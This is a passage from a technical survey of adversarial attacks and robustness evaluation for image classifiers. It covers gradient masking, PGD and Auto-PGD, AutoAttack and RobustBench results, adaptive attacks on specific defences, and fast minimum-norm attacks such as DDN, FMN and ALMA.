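| APGD-CE, a PGD variant that adapts its step size | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| L2 examples made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

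The advantage is large only in the second row. The last row uses the same L2 budget, and examples transferred from the ordinary network left the other network with 8.29% accuracy, far below the 55.77% under direct attack. This is one of the warning signs. (The drop under APGD-CE is weaker evidence, because the paper does not clearly state the norm for that test.)

The L∞ results indicate that the L2 attack missed most of the adversarial examples. A perturbation that changes no value of a CIFAR-10 image by more than 16/255 has an L2 size of at most 3.48, so every adversarial example the L∞ attack found at that budget is also within an L2 budget of 3.5. If both tests used the same network, as they appear to have, its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, far below the 65.52% measured with the L2 attack.

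The accuracy also hardly depended on the budget, falling from 71.17% at an L2 budget of 0.5 to 69.05% at 2. The attack seems to have been unreliable even without reinforcement learning, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7, which allows an average change of 32 grey levels per value. A failing attack is a more likely explanation than the one Zou and colleagues suggest, that deeper networks learn smoother representations.

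Zou and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes the gradients smaller and less consistent in direction. During the attack, gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network (a cosine of about 0.8) and in slightly opposed directions on the one trained with reinforcement learning (about −0.2). This could well hinder an attack. If the path keeps reversing, the attack may also pass through an adversarial example and leave it again. Their version of PGD comes from CleverHans, one of the libraries in which *Indicators of Attack Failure* had found that attacks lost adversarial examples reached at earlier steps.

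Rounding could explain why an L2 attack stalls where an L∞ attack succeeds, though Zou and colleagues do not report a test for this. The L2 attack divides each gradient by its length, so without rounding the gradient's size should not matter. At a multiplier of 100, the example classifier's gradient for the first pixel is −1.8 × 10⁻²⁴. Its sign is still correct, so an L∞ attack takes a full step. An L2 attack must square this number to find the length, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the square to zero.

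They acknowledge that reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial regions in place and only makes them harder to find by following gradients. This is gradient masking, so the 56% figure does not measure robustness.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training has better support. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network trained this way kept 38.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 25.08% for adversarial training with ordinary updates. On examples transferred from the ordinary network, it kept 30.88%, against 9.53%. Masking cannot easily explain this second gap, because the transferred examples do not depend on the defended network's gradients. On CIFAR-100, however, the combined method did worse under APGD-CE, with 17.95% against 19.02%. The difference in training time may have caused the CIFAR-10 gain, and 38.49% is still below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018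 for a different adversarially trained network at almost the same budget.

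## Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack: searching within a fixed budget

Adversarial training held up better than most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018. Its modern form uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack they ran under L∞, to make the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present the attack and the training as two halves of one problem:

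minimise over θ the average, over all images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation is training. If the highest loss within the budget is below log 2, the true class always keeps more than half of the probability, so the label cannot change. But PGD may not find the highest loss, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee robustness.

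### The algorithm

PGD repeats a step and a projection:

1. Start from a random point within the budget. Under L∞, add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Move a distance α in the steepest direction, which is α sign(g) under L∞ and αg/‖g‖₂ under L2.
4. If the perturbation is now larger than ε, project it back to the nearest allowed one.
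5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Under L∞ this is the basic iterative method with a random start. The projection depends on the measure:

L∞: replace each δᵢ by min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

L2: if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂

With ε = 0.15, the L∞ projection changes the perturbation (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) to (−0.15, 0.1, −0.15). The original perturbation has an L2 length of 0.3, so the L2 projection halves every entry, giving (−0.1, 0.05, −0.1). Unlike the L∞ projection, the L2 projection always keeps the perturbation's direction. The attacker then clips the image to the range from 0 to 1. This only moves values closer to the original image, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

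On the example classifier, suppose ε = 0.15, α = 0.05 and the random start is (0.60, 0.45, 0.50). Five steps take the image to (0.35, 0.65, 0.35), where the margin is −0.15 and the label is B. Every other start ends at the same point because the signs of the gradient never change, and a random start can make a difference only when the loss surface is curved.

For training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. After each attack, they updated the weights as if the perturbed image were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions when the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD ended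 up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images.

### 100,000 random starts

To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, until the loss stopped rising. They did this on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

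The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss landscape therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height.

The adversarially trained networks were then tested against several attacks. In the table, "Margin loss" means that PGD maximised the Carlini–Wagner loss, not that the full Carlini–Wagner attack was used.

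| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD with the margin loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD with the margin loss, κ = 50 | 93.9% (40 steps) | – |
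| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

None of the warning signs of gradient masking appears here. Multi-step attacks lower accuracy more than single-step ones, and direct attacks lower it more than transferred ones. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made the attack slightly weaker, if anything. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising this kind of figure, accuracy under a fixed number of PGD steps, as the standard measure of robustness.

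### Is PGD a universal attack?

Mądry and colleagues infer from the similar final losses that PGD may be a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attacker uses only the loss and its gradient. They conjecture that no first-order attacker will find much better maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attackers. They compare this with cryptography, where a system need only be secure against attackers with limited computing power.

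They acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. If the starting points that lead to such a peak filled 1/33,000 of the allowed region, 100,000 random starts would still miss it about 5% of the time. Random starts may also be a poor way to look for it. On the tiny MNIST network for which Carlini and colleagues computed the true minimum distances, random initial steps did little to help the attack escape local minima.

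Attack runs from different starting points can end with similar losses but different predicted labels. With 40 steps on MNIST, 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for some images only some of the starts led to a misclassification. The narrow range of final losses for those images must include the point where the label changes.

A more basic problem is that all 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same step rule. If the gradient of that loss is useless, every run will fail in the same way and the final losses will again be similar. Similar final losses therefore show that PGD is consistent, but not that it gets close to the maximum.

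Later tests support the conjecture for the CIFAR-10 network it came from. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran three different gradient attacks on the public version of that network. Its accuracy was between 44.3% and 44.8% under each attack, and 44.04% when they counted an image as an error if any of their attacks succeeded on it, compared with the reported 47.04%. On the public MNIST network, accuracy was 90.57% under the best gradient attacks but 88.56% under a random search that uses no gradients. Resisting first-order attackers is therefore not enough, although this result doesn't refute a conjecture that is only about them. Other networks resisted PGD almost completely until Croce and Hein changed the loss, so the similar results on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network are probably due as much to its training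 as to PGD.

### Auto-PGD: letting progress set the step size

Croce and Hein trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size. A large step keeps overshooting, and a small one may never get far from the starting point. The right size also depends on the network. In their tests the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so a longer attack was not much stronger, even though it looked more thorough.

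Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel value.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current image x to a point z.
3. Add momentum by moving to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev), where x_prev is the previous image, and project again.
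4. Record the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, continue from the best image found so far.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shrink from 22 steps to 6, so the attack explores widely at first and has more chances to refine its result later. At each checkpoint it halves η if either of two conditions holds:

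- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and η did not change there either.

In the two-pixel calculation for the basic iterative method, steps of 0.1 kept one pixel moving between 0.1 and 0.2. The best loss then stops improving, which triggers a halving of the step size. A plain step of 0.05 from 0.1 takes the pixel to its best value, 0.15.

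Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD against seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations they tried, from 25 to 1,000. With more iterations available, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the first phase of large steps lasted longer.

They then tested three losses on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which was most often the best fixed-step version.

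| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average accuracy by four or five percentage points, while adapting the step size with Auto-PGD lowered it by only one or two. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the other 11 used defences that mask gradients, and a fixed step of 2ε worked best on those.

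### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy fails when large logits saturate the softmax, as in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack much more effective.

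Instead of looking for the right constant, they designed a loss that does not depend on it. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − Z*) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z* is the highest logit among the classes other than y, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator is the true class's lead, as in the margin loss. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio stays the same. With logits of (5, 3, 1) and the first class as the true one, the three losses are:

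| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.143 | −2 | −2/4 = −0.5 |
| (500, 300, 100) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −200/400 = −0.5 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the second cross-entropy and its gradient round to zero. The margin loss becomes 100 times steeper, but this rarely matters under L∞, where each step uses only the sign of the gradient. That may be why the margin loss and DLR gave nearly the same average with fixed steps. But on individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

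The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and positive once it is wrong. But the loss can rise without bringing the image closer to an error. If the logits change from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 3, −1), the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.33, although the true class still leads by 2. The loss also requires at least three classes, so it does not apply to the example classifier.

For a targeted attack on class t, Croce and Hein use

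−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

The fourth logit keeps the attack from stalling when the true class ranks first and the target ranks third. In that case, the original denominator equals the numerator, so the loss is −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient is zero. With logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) and the third class as the target, the new loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it changes with the image.

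### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks:

| Part | What it searches for | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | Each of nine target classes | 100 steps per class |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest perturbation towards each of nine classes | 100 steps per class |
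| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores for the original image. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and it succeeds here when its perturbation fits within ε. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help. AutoAttack runs its parts in sequence, each attacking only the images that survived the earlier ones. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image.

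These settings stay the same for every defence, so defenders cannot overestimate robustness by tuning them badly, whether carelessly or deliberately. Croce and Hein ran the same ensemble on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and for all but one it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

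Five of the CIFAR-10 results show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent under each attack in the ensemble, and labels the network with the first author of the paper that proposed the defence.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
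| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of Pang's network, but with the DLR loss it reduced that accuracy to zero. FAB didn't fool Xiao's network on any image, and Square Attack did best there. Across all 49 networks, the DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best one. The cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

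On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's component attacks against every network trained to resist L∞ attacks except one, whose accuracy several of the components reduced to zero or nearly zero. AutoAttack's estimates can rarely be checked against a proof, but for one MNIST network, its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images keep their correct label at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. AutoAttack may be less accurate on other networks, because training for provable robustness may make a network unusually easy to evaluate.

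For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the boundary that a slight random change can undo them. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

### Defences that need their own attack

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the main reason not to rely on it alone in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences included some adaptive evaluation, up from a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had such evaluations, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. They did this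 with existing techniques, by making better choices of what to attack and which loss to use. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

One of the thirteen is a detector that exploits the habits of standard attacks. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much ground each rival class gains on the predicted class y. For a rival class i, the test statistic is

average over noise of (Zᵢ − Z_y) at the noisy image, plus (Z_y − Zᵢ) at the image itself

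The detector rejects an image when this sum is too large. PGD maximises the loss and so produces overconfident examples, which make the second term large. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop near the boundary, where noise easily changes the label, which makes the first term large. AutoAttack's gradient attacks either maximise a loss or stop near the boundary, so they are also likely to make one of the two terms large.

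Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objective with one that used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match those of an unaltered image from another class. The resulting image is neither overconfident nor unusually close to the boundary. The original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of the new examples. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

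Xiao's defence, k-winners-take-all, interferes with the search. In each layer it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss is divided into small regions with jumps between them. The gradient measures the slope within the current region but not the jumps. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

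They therefore estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at every step. The paper's formula averages gradients at the perturbed images, but its text describes a black-box attack that compares losses, which makes more sense because averaged gradients would still miss the jumps. After 100 steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% that Xiao's paper had claimed. Adding the defence had made the adversarially trained network much less robust. The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, more than 250 times AutoAttack's maximum.

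AutoAttack left a similar network by Xiao with 18.50% accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, lowered this to 7.40% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most, but not all, of the overestimate. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of gradient masking.

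Software can sometimes detect gradient masking, even if it cannot design a remedy. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic check detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With only 12 cases, the paper's 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 64% to 100%.

### RobustBench and its current results

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the main designs that Athalye and colleagues had found to mask gradients. They could also exclude a defence that works, which Croce and colleagues accept in order to get reliable figures.

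The project also publishes lower accuracies when someone finds them with another attack, and the RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. This seems the right way to reconcile the project's approach with the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues. Fixed attacks can rank networks of a familiar kind, but testing a new kind of defence requires an attack that takes its design into account. For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks in the original paper, adding another targeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. All three were adversarially trained, so this result is weak evidence about other defences.

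Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 adversarially trained networks in the ranking. The most robust network in each category was:

| Category | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | That network's accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
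| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. In the first category, the best result was 66.56% in March 2021 and has risen since, while Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.04%. The newest networks in the ranking date from 2024, so progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere.

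Robust networks are still less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. In the first category, Bunzel estimates an average gap of 7.6 points between networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because there is no published figure for the exact one. When Bunzel used only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14 points.

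AutoAttack remains the usual test in 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool. Not everyone runs it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, arguing that it poses no threat to the networks being tested, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. This shortened test is reasonable for comparing adversarially trained networks with one another, but it would be risky for an unfamiliar defence. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB was the strongest single part of AutoAttack against several networks, including Atzmon's.

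*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, rather than the MeanSparse network in Bunzel's data. Both use the WideResNet-94-16 architecture, so the MeanSparse entry may be a modified version of Bartoldson's. Scionis and colleagues raise a different objection, that ranking networks at a single ε can hide changes in their order at other budgets.

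## Faster searches for the smallest perturbation

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack can take 90,000 gradient steps per image because it repeats a long descent for nine values of c. Most later minimum-norm attacks finish in one run of a hundred to a thousand steps. During that run, they adjust a limit on the perturbation's size, update the penalty's weight, or follow the decision boundary towards the original image.

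### Growing and shrinking the radius

Rony and colleagues observe that the fixed-budget problem is the easier of the two, because projection can enforce a limit on size but not a condition on the label. Their 2018 attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), therefore holds the perturbation at a set L2 length, the radius, and changes the radius at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, rescale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
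2. If the current image already has a wrong label, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius, clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and round them to 8-bit levels.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation found at any step. In the experiments, the radius starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. With these settings, 100 consecutive reductions shrink the radius to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

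On the grey image of the example classifier, the gradient always has the same direction, so only the radius matters. The original label is A, so the radius first grows to 1.05. That is far beyond the boundary at 0.2, and the next 33 updates all shrink it. Without rounding, the search then settles into a pattern:

| Step | Radius | Margin | Label | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.2034 | −0.010 | B | × 0.95 |
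| 34 | 0.1932 | 0.020 | A | × 1.05 |
| 35 | 0.2029 | −0.009 | B | × 0.95 |
| 36 | 0.1927 | 0.022 | A | × 1.05 |
| 37 | 0.2024 | −0.007 | B | × 0.95 |

Each reduction followed by an increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations get closer to the boundary by 0.25% of the radius per pair of steps. The smallest successful radius is 0.2004 after 45 steps and 0.2001 after 86.

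DDN can use cross-entropy because it does not balance the loss against a distance. The radius depends only on the predicted label, and rescaling the gradient discards its magnitude. But rescaling cannot help if the gradient has rounded to zero, which can happen on a distilled network.

Rony and his co-authors compared untargeted versions of DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images per dataset:

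| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Average L2 size | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 1.396 | 857 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 0.154 | 1,793 s |
| | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 0.148 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 0.469 | 127,756 s |
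| | DDN | 100 | 0.383 | 594 s |
| | DDN | 1,000 | 0.362 | 5,934 s |

With 100 steps, DDN was more than 200 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack on every dataset. Its perturbations were 4% longer on MNIST, 3% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on ImageNet, where DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. The Carlini–Wagner attack does much worse when limited to 100 steps. Its average perturbation length on ImageNet was 0.986 even with settings tuned for that limit. In targeted attacks with 1,000 steps, DDN's perturbations were as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST and 2% longer on CIFAR-10.

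DeepFool had a smaller median perturbation than DDN on ImageNet, 0.266 against 0.319, but it failed on 1.5% of the images. The comparison may be unfair to DDN, which rounded its images at every step. A perturbation of either size, spread evenly over an Inception v3 image, changes each pixel value by less than a fifth of a grey level.

DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry's public network. But Mądry's network was trained against L∞ perturbations, so an L2 test puts it at a disadvantage.

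### Estimating the distance to the boundary

DDN's rescaling does not carry over well to other measures. Under L0 it is useless, because making every change smaller leaves the number of changed pixels as it was. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, developed a version for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ called Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). Let m be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and δ* the smallest successful perturbation so far. The radius ε follows three rules:

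no success yet: ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖∇m‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

current label correct, after an earlier success: ε ← ε(1 + γ)

current label wrong: ε ← the smaller of ε(1 − γ) and ‖δ*‖ₚ

The first rule adds DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance to the perturbation's current size, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a starting radius. The factor γ decays during the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. After setting the radius, FMN takes one gradient step to lower m. It then projects the perturbation back if it is larger than ε and leaves a smaller one unchanged. The L0 projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

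For the grey image, the first rule gives exact distances of 0.6/5 = 0.12 under L∞, 0.6/3 = 0.2 under L2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3 under L1. Taken literally, the attack would then stall, because the perturbation lands on the boundary, where m is zero instead of negative, and the next estimate adds nothing to the radius. DeepFool's extra 2% avoids this. On a real network, an estimate that is slightly too long also carries the image across the boundary.

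The experiments gave every attack about 1,000 queries (forward passes through the network) and picked the best settings for each image. This table shows the median L2 size on four adversarially trained or ordinary networks, with the number of queries each attack took to get within 10% of its final result in brackets:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
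| MNIST, Mądry | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.78 (335) | 2.56 (15) | 2.50 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |

A query took about the same time in all three attacks, so FMN's advantage over Carlini–Wagner comes from needing fewer steps. The figure of 4.22 is a poor guide to what Carlini–Wagner can achieve with more time. Rony and colleagues had measured a median of 2.11 with the full search over c, on what is probably the same network, which is still 71% larger than FMN's result.

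FMN needed more than 100 steps to converge in 13 of the 56 combinations of network, measure and type of attack that Pintor and colleagues report, mostly under L0 and L1, although they write that it rarely needs more than 100. DDN beat FMN on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness (0.79 against 0.94). Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps on that network. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, starts with an unlimited radius so that the first steps are not restricted.

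### Learning the weight of the penalty

Distances based on human perception often have no simple projection, so it is hard to keep a perturbation within a fixed radius. A penalty works for any distance with a gradient, but its weight is hard to choose. Rony and colleagues' 2020 attack, ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), uses a penalty and updates its weight at every step.

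The condition on the label is h < 0, where h is the difference-of-logits ratio with its sign reversed, so that h is positive while the label is correct. ALMA minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(h)

where D is the distance and P is a penalty with two adjustable numbers, the multiplier μ and the parameter ρ:

P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0

P(h) = μh/(1 − ρh) if h < 0

The slope of P at h = 0 is μ. It is steeper while the label is still correct and flatter once the label is wrong. After each step, the attack moves μ part of the way towards the current slope:

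μ ← αμ + (1 − α)P′(h)

Suppose μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9. If h = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If h = −0.5, the slope is 0.444 and μ falls to 0.94. The multiplier can therefore settle only on the boundary, where h is zero. For the grey image, with the margin as h and the squared L2 distance as D, the multiplier would settle at 2/15, the value of c at which the margin loss first reached the boundary in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

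A textbook augmented Lagrangian method approximately minimises the whole objective before each update of μ. That proved too slow for an attack, but updating μ at every step made μ fluctuate. On one MNIST digit, averaging μ with α = 0.9 reduced the size of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has not yet found an adversarial example and h has fallen by less than 5%. The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

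The authors report a median for each network and combine the medians with a geometric mean, using four networks for MNIST and three each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Success rates below 99% are in brackets.

| Attack | Gradients per CIFAR-10 image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 78,079 | – (40%) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 1.77 (96%) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
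| ALMA | 100 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With 100 steps, ALMA matched the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and clearly beat it on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack's 40% success rate on MNIST is low mainly because of one network, trained for provable robustness, on which it succeeded for only 3% of the images. With that result, the geometric mean over the four networks would be 42% even if the attack had always succeeded on the other three.

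Under L1 on ImageNet, FMN found smaller perturbations than ALMA, with a median of 7.6 against 12.1. The paper presents this as a trade-off for a lower success rate (94% against 100%). The median counts each failure as infinitely large, so failures cannot have lowered it. FMN was therefore better on typical images, although ALMA failed less often.

ALMA also worked with CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference, and with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. In three of four comparisons, 1,000 steps of ALMA gave smaller distances than a Carlini–Wagner attack using the same measures. The Carlini–Wagner attack used at least five times as many gradients in most cases. The exception was LPIPS on CIFAR-10, where the distance was 0.0060 for ALMA and 0.0047 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

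### Following the boundary

A gradient at the original image can be useless, as on a network that masks gradients. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, therefore begin at the other end. Their attack takes the nearest image in the dataset that has a different label, and uses up to ten bisection steps between it and the original to find the boundary. From there it walks along the boundary towards the original image x. At the current point x̃, it chooses the step s that solves

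minimise ‖x − x̃ − s‖ₚ over s, subject to b · s = −m(x̃), ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + s ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here b is the gradient of the margin m, so the equation keeps the next point on the boundary as far as a flat approximation can. The limit r keeps the step short enough for that approximation to hold. (The paper prints the equation without the minus sign, which would double the margin instead of removing it.)

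On Mądry's MNIST network, the attack's median L2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN, after extensive tuning of all three. On his CIFAR-10 network, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73 respectively. The approach therefore seems to help most where the gradients near the original image are poor. It also depends on its starting point and has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. When Rony and colleagues tried to include the attack in their tests, the official implementation kept crashing.

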